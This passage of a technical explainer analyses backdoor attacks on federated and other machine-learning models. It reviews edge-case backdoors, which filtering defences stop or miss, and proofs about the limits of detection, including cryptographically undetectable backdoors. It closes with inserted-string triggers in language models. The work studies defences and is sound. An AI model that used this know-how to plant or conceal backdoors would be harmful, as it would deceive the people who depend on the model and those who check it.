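The server can examine the update $\Delta_i = w_i - w$ that each participant $i$ proposes to the joint model. Wang and colleagues tested their edge-case attack against five ways of handling these updates.

Norm clipping limits the length of each update to $c$. If an update $\Delta_i$ is longer, the server multiplies it by $c/\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$, which shortens it without changing its direction.

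Krum looks for the update with the closest neighbours. With $n$ updates, of which the server wants to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, each update gets the score

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Multi-Krum keeps the $n-f$ updates with the lowest scores and averages them.

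The geometric median is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance $\sum_i \lVert z-\Delta_i\rVert$ to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, a single distant update shifts it less than it would shift an average. Finally, the server can add a small random number to every weight of the combined model to try to mask an attacker's contribution.

Suppose a model has a single weight, five participants propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0, and the server is configured to tolerate one attacker.

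| Rule | What the server does | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all five | 1.74 |
| Norm clipping, limit of 2 | Shortens 4.0 to 2.0, then averages | 1.34 |
| Krum | Keeps only 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Multi-Krum | Discards 4.0, averages the rest | 1.18 |
| Geometric median | Takes the middle value | 1.20 |
| Noise | Averages all five, adds a random amount | 1.74 plus noise |

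None of these rules depends on why one participant proposed 4.0. That participant may be an attacker or an honest person whose photographs are unlike everyone else's.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from applying most of these rules. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to their update and the other subtracts. If Alice's update is 3, Bob's is 5 and their number is 40, the server receives 43 and −35. Neither figure reveals anything about the original update, but they still add up to 8. The server can add noise to that total, but it cannot run Krum or Multi-Krum, or clip updates itself, because it would need to see each update separately. An operator who wants to screen participants therefore has to give them less privacy.

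### What the defences stopped

In Wang and colleagues' tests on the aircraft task, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attacker who only changed training data. Training on mislabelled aircraft usually moved the attacker's model far from the joint model, so its update stood out. Norm clipping and the geometric median only slowed the attack, and the backdoor still formed as the attacker kept taking part.

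The defences did less well on tweets, where Krum stopped the data-only attack but Multi-Krum did not. Adding noise weakened the aircraft backdoor but also lowered the model's overall accuracy. Stronger attacks, in which the attacker also controlled the weights they sent, got past the defences. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attack would defeat every possible defence.

Krum also keeps a single update instead of averaging them all, so if it selects a malicious one, that participant's model becomes the new joint model.

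### Honest participants whom the filters rejected

Wang and colleagues tested whom Krum and Multi-Krum excluded by dividing the Southwest pictures among the attacker and ten honest participants and counting how often the server accepted each participant's update. Krum never accepted an update from anyone who held Southwest pictures, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one from an honest holder, but only when the server selected several honest holders in the same round.

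Krum's formula suggests why holders did better when another holder was in the same round. A lone holder's nearest neighbours are all ordinary participants, so the distances are large. Two holders are closer to each other, which lowers both their scores. But if ten of 200 participants are holders and ten participants are drawn at random each round, only about 8% of rounds would include two or more holders.

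Krum rejects nearly every participant in each round, so a single rejection means little. But random selection would have accepted the ten honest holders about 25 times in 500 rounds. An ordinary participant also loses little by being left out, because the server will probably accept someone else with similar pictures, but nobody besides the ten holders had the Southwest pictures.

Another experiment measured what exclusion did to the model's answers. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 participants, all of whom took part in every round. They gave one honest participant 588 extra pictures of aircraft from another airline, WOW, all correctly labelled "airplane". The attacker held Southwest aircraft labelled "truck" and attacked for 50 rounds in a row. As a measure of fairness, the researchers divided the model's accuracy on the worst-served participant's data by its accuracy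 on the best-served participant's data:

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

A model that is right 45% of the time for one participant and 90% for another has a ratio of 0.5. Equal accuracy for everyone gives a ratio of 1.

Krum excluded the attacker, and the backdoor stayed weak. It also excluded the participant with the WOW pictures, because that participant's update differed too much from the rest. The model then classified WOW aircraft poorly, and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the model learned from the WOW pictures and the ratio was higher, but it also learned the backdoor.

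This participant was an extreme case, since each participant's share of CIFAR-10 was about 556 pictures and more than half of this person's showed one airline. Someone with five such pictures among several hundred would send a much more ordinary update. The experiment does not show how much rare data a participant can hold before Krum rejects their update.

Adding noise caused a similar problem without rejecting anyone. As Wang and colleagues added more noise, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest aircraft than on ordinary CIFAR-10 aircraft or the whole test set. This is probably because the model had learned the rare aircraft from few examples, so small changes to its weights could more easily undo that learning.

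A server that filters out unusual updates to stop edge-case attacks will therefore also exclude honest people with unusual data, who are the people an edge-case backdoor is most likely to harm. However, a picture of a Southwest aircraft labelled "truck" pushes the model towards a different answer than the same picture labelled "airplane", so the two updates differ. Krum ignores this difference because it measures only how far each update lies from its neighbours, but a different measurement might separate malicious updates from honest ones.

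### Retesting the older rules

Dao and colleagues also ran their benchmark with several of these rules in place. The table gives average attack success near the end of the attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, edge case | CIFAR-10, patch | FEMNIST, edge case | FEMNIST, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 58.2% | 91.6% | 65.2% |
| Norm clipping | 46.8% | 48.9% | 93.8% | 66.9% |
| Geometric median | 54.0% | 81.0% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
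| Krum | 32.5% | 5.1% | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 35.4% | 12.2% | – | – |

Krum almost eliminated the patch backdoor on the FEMNIST handwriting dataset but did nothing against the edge-case trigger. Handwriting varies between writers, so honest updates may already be diverse enough to hide a participant with unusual digits. But that variation did not hide the patch, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Dao and colleagues write that Multi-Krum brought the edge-case attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 20%, but their results show 35.4%. They also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know.

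The benchmark also measured how many honest participants a detector flags. BackdoorIndicator, which uses data from outside the model's task to test the submitted models, caught 99.2% of the malicious updates in the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10. But only 13.6% of the updates it flagged were malicious, so it flagged more than six honest updates for every malicious one. The attack still succeeded 24.4% of the time.

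### Filtering by internal representation

Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, present a method called FeRA that examines how each submitted model represents images. The server keeps 64 images of its own and runs them through every participant's model. Let $H_i$ be the table of internal representations from participant $i$'s model, with one row per image, and $H$ the table from the current joint model. FeRA examines the difference

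$$D_i = H_i - H$$

and measures both its total size and how much its rows vary along their main direction. The researchers observed that honest training on varied data changed the representations in varied ways, while backdoor training changed them more uniformly. FeRA flags a participant whose changes are small and uniform, whose model is poorly aligned with the joint model, and who closely resembles another participant. A separate check looks for unusually large changes. The server doesn't exclude flagged participants but reduces the weight of their updates to a tenth.

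On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, FeRA reduced the edge-case attack's success rate from 89.8% to 0.9%. Clean accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 88.1% without a defence. On unevenly divided data, the attack's success rate was between 0.6% and 4.8%. The rate was 84.3% with Multi-Krum and 13.8% with FLAME, which clusters similar updates, clips them and adds noise.

FLAME did far worse in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, where the edge-case attack succeeded 58.0% of the time. Multi-Krum stopped the aircraft attack in 2020 but barely affected it here. The studies differ in their networks, attackers and training schedules, so one good result for a defence, including FeRA's, is weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

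FeRA's results also don't show how honest participants with rare data would fare. It ranks participants against each other in every round, so it can flag someone even when nobody is attacking. It may also penalize different honest participants than Krum does. Someone with a varied collection that includes a few rare aircraft might pass, while someone who photographs only one airline could produce the uniform changes that FeRA flags. That person's changes would then count at a tenth of their usual weight.

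### Who gets rejected

Two defences from 2026 offer better evidence about honest participants, although neither team tested edge-case triggers. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) designed *FedSurrogate* to reduce wrongful rejections. The server finds the layers where participants' updates differ most in direction and groups participants by those layers. It then uses each participant's record from earlier rounds to correct both wrongful flags and missed attackers. It replaces only the suspicious layers of a flagged model with layers from a similar trusted participant, and gives the resulting model less weight.

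In the FedSurrogate paper's experiments, with 20 participants and patch-like triggers, the defence kept attack success below 2.1% and wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest participants. FLAME wrongly flagged about 32%, and Snowball, another filter, flagged 87.6%. This shows that a defence against patches need not reject a third of its honest users. But the model could still lose what an honest participant taught it about a rare aircraft, if that knowledge is stored in the layers that the server replaces.

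An average rejection rate can also hide a much higher rate for a few participants. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tests FedMAST, a method that compares many properties of each update with those of other updates in the round and with earlier rounds. Across six attacks, FedMAST wrongly rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five of the participants' datasets. Those five supplied 6.5% of the honest updates and accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections, which leaves a rate of roughly 10% for everyone else.

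Unusual label proportions do not seem to explain why the server rejects some honest participants more often than others. In one attack setting, Subramanian and colleagues found that it rejected updates from the five most affected honest participants 83% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. Yet these five had an ordinary mix of labels. The most common class made up 43.3% of their data, against 45.9% in the whole population. They may have held unusual pictures within ordinary classes, as someone with photos of Southwest aircraft would, but the researchers did not test this.

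Despite these rejections, the model's average accuracy fell only from 95.7% before the attack began to 95.3% in the final round. An operator who checked only average accuracy and attack success would conclude that the defence did almost no harm. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the method separately for each participant. This might help an honest participant whose updates are consistently unusual, but it would require care because a persistent attacker's updates may be consistently unusual too.

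FeRA, FedSurrogate and FedMAST require the server to examine individual updates or models, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. Obioma and colleagues suggest examining them inside protected hardware so that the operator cannot see participants' data.

### Collecting the rare examples

An operator can also make rare inputs less rare by collecting correctly labelled examples of them. Wang and colleagues found that such examples weaken the backdoor when honest participants hold them, but this works only if the server accepts those participants' updates. Krum rejected every update from honest participants who held Southwest pictures, so a server that uses it could distribute correct examples and then discard what participants learned from them.

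The operator could avoid this by getting the pictures from public sources or volunteers and training the joint model on them directly, or the server could give copies to so many participants that their updates no longer stand out. The second approach might work, as suggested by the rounds in which Multi-Krum accepted updates from several holders together, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on a large scale. With either approach, a handful of examples may not be enough, since the attack remained fairly strong when honest participants held half of the rare pictures.

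Collected examples are also useful for testing. Suppose a developer has 50 photographs of Southwest aircraft and the model normally classifies 45 correctly. If a backdoor reduces that to 25, the problem is obvious.

A developer could start by collecting data from groups for whom mistakes would do the most harm, or examples of inputs the service will soon receive, such as Swedish handwriting before a launch in Sweden. Participants who may have been wrongly rejected are another possible source. FedMAST keeps a pseudonymous record for each participant, so an operator could notice that it keeps rejecting the same few and ask them for labelled examples. Someone independent would have to check the labels, because some of these participants may be attackers.

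## What has been proved about the limits of detection

An experiment can show that a detector misses one attack, but a better detector may appear the next year. A theorem can cover every detector of some kind, though theorems about backdoors often rely on assumptions that are far from how people train and check real models.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues published three theoretical results alongside their edge-case attack. Theorem 1 connects backdoors to adversarial examples, the small computed changes to an input that make an untampered network give a wrong answer.

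An attacker can make a fully connected network mislabel a list $D_{\text{edge}}$ of unaltered pictures by changing the weights of only one layer, while keeping the network's answers on a list $D$ of ordinary pictures the same. This is possible if the layer meets a certain condition and if, before the weights are changed, each picture $x$ in $D_{\text{edge}}$ could be given the attacker's label by adding a change $\varepsilon(x)$ shorter than $\varepsilon$.

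To prove this, let $a(x)$ be the activations that enter the layer and $W$ its weights. The new weights $W'$ have to satisfy

$$W'a(x) = W a(x)\ \text{ for } x\in D, \qquad W'a(x) = W a(x+\varepsilon(x))\ \text{ for } x\in D_{\text{edge}}$$

For an unaltered aircraft, the changed layer produces the output that the original layer would produce for the adversarially altered one. The later layers are the same as before, so they turn this output into "truck". The equations are linear in $W'$, and the smallest change that solves them satisfies

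$$\|W-W'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. The number $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations, and it is close to zero when one picture's activations are nearly a weighted sum of the others'.

The condition is that no picture's activations, in either list, are exactly a weighted sum of the others'. A layer can meet it only if it has at least as many inputs as there are pictures. In the aircraft experiment the network's final layer had 512 inputs, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper doubted the condition on the grounds that activations in real networks tend to be highly correlated. Strong correlation makes $\rho$ small and the bound large. With 196 aircraft and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.14 if $\rho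 = 5$ but 70 if $\rho = 0.01$. Since the theorem assumes that $W$ has a norm of at most 1, a change of 70 would not be small.

If the condition holds, an attacker can backdoor the network even if it has no adversarial examples. The layer can then produce any chosen output for each listed picture, so the attacker could make it give every aircraft the same output as one particular real truck. Adversarial examples matter only because they keep the weight change small.

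Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. The theorem supports this only narrowly, because it shows only that backdoored weights exist close to the original ones. Training on poisoned data might never reach those weights, and a defender might notice if it did. The guarantee also covers only the inputs on the two lists, so the backdoor might fail on a new photograph of the same aircraft.

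There is also a proven lower bound on the weight change. The change cannot be small if a picture that the attacker wants mislabelled has nearly the same activations as one whose label must stay the same. This gives the attacker a reason to choose unusual pictures.

### Comparing a network with the right answers

In Proposition 1 of the same paper, a defender has a network $f$ with ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and a function $g$ that gives the right answer for every input. Deciding whether $f$ and $g$ agree on every input whose $n$ values lie between 0 and 1 is NP-hard. A method that always did this quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

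The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Wang and colleagues turn a list of $m$ clauses into a network

$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) - m + 1\Big)$$

With 1 for true and 0 for false, $f_i(x)$ is 1 if clause $i$ holds and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if all the clauses hold and 0 if any fails, because a single failure limits the sum to at most $m-1$. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't create extra solutions, because they can always be rounded to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. The defender compares $f$ with a function $g$ that is zero everywhere, and the two differ somewhere exactly when the clauses have a solution.

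This worst-case result shows that networks encoding difficult logic puzzles are hard to check, but a network trained on photographs may not be.

The premise about $g$ is a bigger problem, because anyone who had the right answer for every possible input would not need the network. An exact comparison with $g$ would also do little to detect backdoors. A classifier that is right 95% of the time differs from $g$ on 5% of inputs, so the comparison would find a difference even if nobody had tampered with the classifier.

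### A backdoor in a tiny region

Proposition 2 states that a backdoor can occupy such a small part of the input space that defenders who search by gradients will almost certainly miss it. These searches change an input in small steps, in whichever direction most affects the output. The result is for uniform data, where each of an input's $n$ values is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

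Wang and colleagues prove it with two networks of one neuron each. Write $\bar x$ for the average of the input's values. The networks are

$$f(x)=\max(\bar x-1,\,0), \qquad g(x)=\max(\bar x-b,\,0)$$

The average cannot exceed 1, so $f$ is zero on every input. The other network, $g$, is positive only where the average exceeds the threshold $b$. Everywhere else both networks have zero output and zero gradient, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow.

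The preprint's proof contains an error. It sets $b=\tfrac12$ and bounds the probability of the region where the networks differ by $e^{-n/2}$. But $\tfrac12$ is the mean of $\bar x$, and replacing every $x_i$ with $1-x_i$ swaps the inputs with $\bar x$ above $\tfrac12$ and those with $\bar x$ below it. A random starting point therefore lands in the region with probability one half.

A higher threshold repairs the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives

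$$\Pr\left[\bar x\ge \tfrac12+t\right]\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

With $b=\tfrac34$, $t=\tfrac14$ and the probability is at most $e^{-n/8}$. For a small digit image with $n=784$, that is about $3\times10^{-43}$. The networks still differ when every value is 1, where $g$ gives $\tfrac14$ and $f$ gives 0. The published bound of $e^{-n/2}$ would need $t=\tfrac12$, which leaves only that single point. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues describe the region as "vanishingly small" instead of exponentially small and omit the proof sketch, so the main text does not repeat or correct the error.

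Even the repaired result has little bearing on real detection. A defender who can read a single neuron's weights can immediately see that it responds to bright inputs, and can test an all-white one. The assumption of uniform data, which another reviewer of Wang and colleagues asked about, is very strong because an image drawn this way is pure noise. Neural Cleanse also searches by gradients, and it often finds simple patches in trained networks.

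### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical guess. Clean labelled examples come from a distribution $P_0$ and the attacker's examples from another, $P_b$. If the attacker poisons a share $\gamma$, the training data come from the mixture

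$$P_1=\gamma P_b+(1-\gamma)P_0$$

A fair coin $J$ decides whether the training data are clean or poisoned. The detector $g$ receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to guess $J$. Its risk is the probability of a wrong guess, and it counts as an $\alpha$-error detector if

$$\Pr[g\neq J]\le\alpha\quad\text{for every allowed pair }(P_0,P_b)$$

Random guessing achieves $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The definition has to exclude attackers who barely change the data, because nobody could detect them. Pichler and colleagues therefore require a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$ between $P_0$ and $P_b$. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. A distance of 1 means the distributions do not overlap.

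Their main theorem applies even to a detector with the full training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$. If $\beta$ is above zero and the number of possible examples $|\mathcal X|$ is infinite, no detector beats random guessing against every attacker. If $|\mathcal X|$ is finite but large, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

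examples. The reasoning resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that clean data are random draws from a million different cards, and that the attacker draws only from a secret set of 1,000. The distance is 0.999, so anyone who knew the set would notice within a few draws. A detector that does not know it can look only for repeated cards, because cards picked at random have nothing else in common. After 20 draws from the secret set, the chance that no card has appeared twice is still about 83%. The formula gives a minimum of 40 draws for an error of 10%.

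Real inputs have far more possible values. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, the minimum sizes are as follows.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | $256^{3072}$ | $10^{3697}$ |
| MNIST digits | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ |
| Adult, census records | $10^{21.86}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Heart Disease, patient records | $10^{13.51}$ | $10^{5}$ |
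| Iris, flower measurements | $10^{6.35}$ | about 60 |

Of these, only Iris, with 150 flowers, meets the minimum size, and meeting it does not guarantee that a detector exists. Pichler and colleagues prove that one exists when the number of possible examples is small enough, but their guarantee requires far more data than the minimum. With just ten possible examples and 10% of the data poisoned, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% requires about 26,500 training examples.

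The theorem concerns an attacker chosen to defeat a particular detector, so a detector can still work well against patches. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection succeeds in specific settings. But they rule out a detector that needs no assumptions about the attacker or the data, which agrees with the informal argument about cats in hats.

The theorem is less discouraging than the table suggests, for two reasons. It allows any clean distribution, including one in which all $256^{3072}$ pixel combinations are equally likely, although photographs make up a minute share of them. It also doesn't require the poisoned data to have any particular effect on the model, so a detector can count as a failure even if the poisoned data it misses are useless to the attacker.

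#### The link to out-of-distribution detection

A detector with the training set and some clean examples has to decide whether both came from the same source. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising data that differs from known data. Pichler and colleagues compare this detector with an ideal one that is given $P_0$ and $P_b$ exactly. They prove that, with enough clean examples, the first detector can perform arbitrarily close to the ideal one if and only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable for the allowed distributions. Learnable here means that some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of clean examples grows.

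The ideal detector has limits too. Its risk is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If an attacker poisons 150 examples but their distribution differs from the clean one by only 0.001, even this detector is wrong at least 42.5% of the time.

### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* starts with a different attacker, a company that trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires the company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

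Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm $A$ reports a backdoor almost equally often for both:

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\approx 0$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. In the black-box version of the definition, $A$ can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. In the white-box version, $A$ also gets the model's complete description, including every weight. Each guarantee depends on a cryptographic assumption that is widely believed but unproven.

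| Guarantee | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| White-box | Random Fourier features: one hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| White-box | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights | Finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network is hard |

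The black-box backdoor is triggered only by inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can efficiently forge without the key. In the white-box cases, the random numbers used to build the model hide a pattern that only the key holder can use.

The white-box guarantee covers every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. The families of practical attacks that researchers measured all left some noticeable trace, but the theorem shows that a backdoor can leave no trace that a defender could find in a reasonable time.

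But the models are much simpler than the networks most people use, and their hidden weights stay random instead of adapting to the data. The attacker also has to control the training. The paper suggests that a backdoor planted only by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find the poison.

The backdoor may also give the attacker less power than it seems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the Fourier-feature case, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides. A bank that used this classifier would therefore be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if the trainer were honest.

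A 2024 extension covers a wider class of networks and language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical because even the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for pretrained image classifiers, though it compares the backdoored model with a clean version that has random noise added to its weights.

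#### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds regardless of the detector's computing power. It covers deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses $n$ input values into a smaller number $m$. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the first layer compresses heavily. With 100 to 1 compression, the bound would be about 0.1, so a detector might still do slightly better than guessing.

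The key to this backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. Unlike in stop-sign attacks, the trainer cannot choose a target label, but could hide a real change from a system that should react to it.

Every honestly trained model of this type also contains such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing one of these pairs. An inspector with unlimited time could find the pairs in an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and still not know whether the trainer had planted them.

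### When a defender can succeed

Christiano and colleagues give the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input triggers a backdoor, rather than judging the whole model. They define this task as a game over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
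3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen $f$. If the attacker knew the trigger earlier, they could choose an $f$ that already had an exception at that input, then remove the exception to produce the backdoored version. The original function would then look backdoored and the backdoored one would look clean, so the defender could do no better than guess.

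With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of labels. It measures how flexible the class is.

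The winning strategy is to predict the function's output at the given input and compare it with the actual output. The defender draws $m-1$ random inputs, records the function's outputs on them, and makes the prediction using a known learning method whose error is at most $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)/m$. A mismatch counts as a vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and follows the majority.

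Suppose the VC dimension is 10, the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, and each sample contains $m=1{,}000$ inputs. The prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the chance that a sample includes an altered input is also below 1%. A larger sample would improve the predictions but would be more likely to include altered inputs. Voting removes most of the errors caused by unlucky samples, but not all the errors of the learning method, which may fail on the same input every time.

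For very flexible classes this strategy stops working. With a VC dimension of a million and the same $\varepsilon$, the product is 10, above 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything better than guessing. Neural networks can have VC dimensions larger than their number of weights. The proof of this limit uses a set of inputs whose labels are all independent of one another, so when the attacker flips one label, the others contain no information about what it should have been.

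Limited computing power makes the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes networks of practical size. For decision trees, which compute their output through a sequence of simple tests, a defender can run its check in the time it takes to run a single tree, if all inputs are equally likely.

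### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses a method that replaces the model's answer at $x$ with its average answer near $x$:

$$h_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_z\big[h(x+z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. In one dimension, suppose the model's score is −1 everywhere except in an interval of width 0.01, where a backdoor makes it +1. Averaging over an interval of width 1 changes the score inside the backdoor to −0.98, so the backdoor no longer changes the answer.

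The theorem guarantees that inputs much closer together than $\sigma$ receive nearly the same answer, however the attacker built the model. Guaranteeing that the answers are also accurate requires further assumptions, mainly that the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. Adding more noise makes the answers less accurate. The defender also needs to know how much a trigger can change an input, and an attacker who can make changes larger than $\sigma$ is unaffected.

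Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), whose work Christiano and colleagues summarise, study ways to recover good answers from a suspect model for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. The easiest case to follow is an exactly linear function, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For any shift $r$,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

If the function a model is meant to compute is linear, a defender can recover the correct answer at a suspect input $x$ without querying the model there. The defender picks a uniformly random $r$, queries the model at $x+r$ and at $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs is uniformly random, so if the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 0.002%, whether or not $x$ is a trigger. This method does not carry over to image classifiers, because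 recognising objects in photographs is far from linear.

A customer could verify the training by requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. But the white-box backdoors require no change to either, so the customer would also have to supply the random numbers or check how the trainer generated them. Proving all this takes much more work than the training itself, and it does not help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

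Retraining a model a little is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that every network has an equivalent network of similar size whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A developer would probably notice that retraining had changed nothing, but the backdoor would remain.

### Patches, edge cases or neither

Most of these theorems concern backdoors in general, or a kind of trigger that differs from both patches and edge cases.

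| Result | Patches | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples imply a backdoor | Yes, for a fixed list of triggered pictures | Yes, for a fixed list of rare pictures |
| Exact comparison is NP-hard | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Gradient searches miss a tiny region | Not specifically | In name only |
| No detector works against every attacker | Not specifically | Not specifically |
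| Cryptographic backdoors of 2022 | Partly: the trigger is a small change to the input | No |
| Guarantee against unlimited computing power | No target label | No target label |
| Defence by prediction and voting | Only if chance picks the trigger | Only if chance picks the trigger |
| Averaging over noise | Only if the change is small | No |

The white-box backdoors of 2022 are the most similar to a patch, because the same change works on every input. In the Fourier-feature backdoor, the change also affects only a few of the input's values. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can reuse the trigger, as they could with a sticker. But none of these results shows that a patch planted through poisoned data is undetectable. The main theorem about such patches, on memorization capacity, concerns whether an attack can succeed.

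The framework of Pichler and colleagues offers some hope of detecting patches. If the poisoned examples could never occur in clean data, then $\beta=0$ and the lower bound disappears. A defender who knew that the corner of every clean digit image was dark could find the BadNets pixel by checking that corner, and one who knew every picture's correct label could find a Southwest aircraft labelled "truck".

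Wang and colleagues present Proposition 2 as a reason to use edge cases, but its region is far rarer than any natural input. The probability that an input falls in the region is $3\times10^{-43}$, so a service receiving ten million inputs a day would wait, on average, more than $10^{35}$ days for one to arrive by chance. In practice, only the attacker would set off such a backdoor, whereas photographs of one airline's aircraft turn up regularly.

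Averaging over noise fails on edge cases because adding a little noise to the picture does not turn it into an ordinary one. A slightly noisy photograph of a Southwest aircraft still shows a Southwest aircraft, and the model still classifies it as a truck.

Prediction and voting looks more promising, since other aircraft are evidence that the answer should be "airplane". However, the guarantee does not apply, because an edge-case attacker picks the trigger deliberately. A method that is wrong on 1% of inputs on average can be wrong on every picture in a group that makes up one input in 100,000. The method would probably work better when the rare group closely resembles common groups with the same label. Southwest aircraft resemble other aircraft, but a Swedish 7 may look more like an American 1 than an American 7, in which case the prediction would match the attacker's label.

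## Inserted strings and rare topics as triggers in language models

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker can use an odd string of characters in the prompt as a trigger, much like a sticker on a stop sign. The trigger can also be a topic, name or file path that some users mention anyway. Wang and colleagues' edge-case tests, for example, used tweets about Lanthimos and sentences about Athens.

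### Which text triggers resemble patches

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor with an inserted string $T$ as a rule with two cases. If $p^b$ gives the probabilities of the model's normal replies and $p^t$ those of the replies the attacker wants, then for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^t(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T\\ p^b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

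An inserted string is a patch trigger, like a hat or a mug in a photo. The attacker can choose it before knowing the prompt, and deleting it leaves an ordinary prompt with the same correct answer. Unlike a sticker, which hides part of the image, the string leaves the whole original request in place.

A topic cannot be deleted this way. If you remove the composer from a question about a composer's symphonies, there is no question left.

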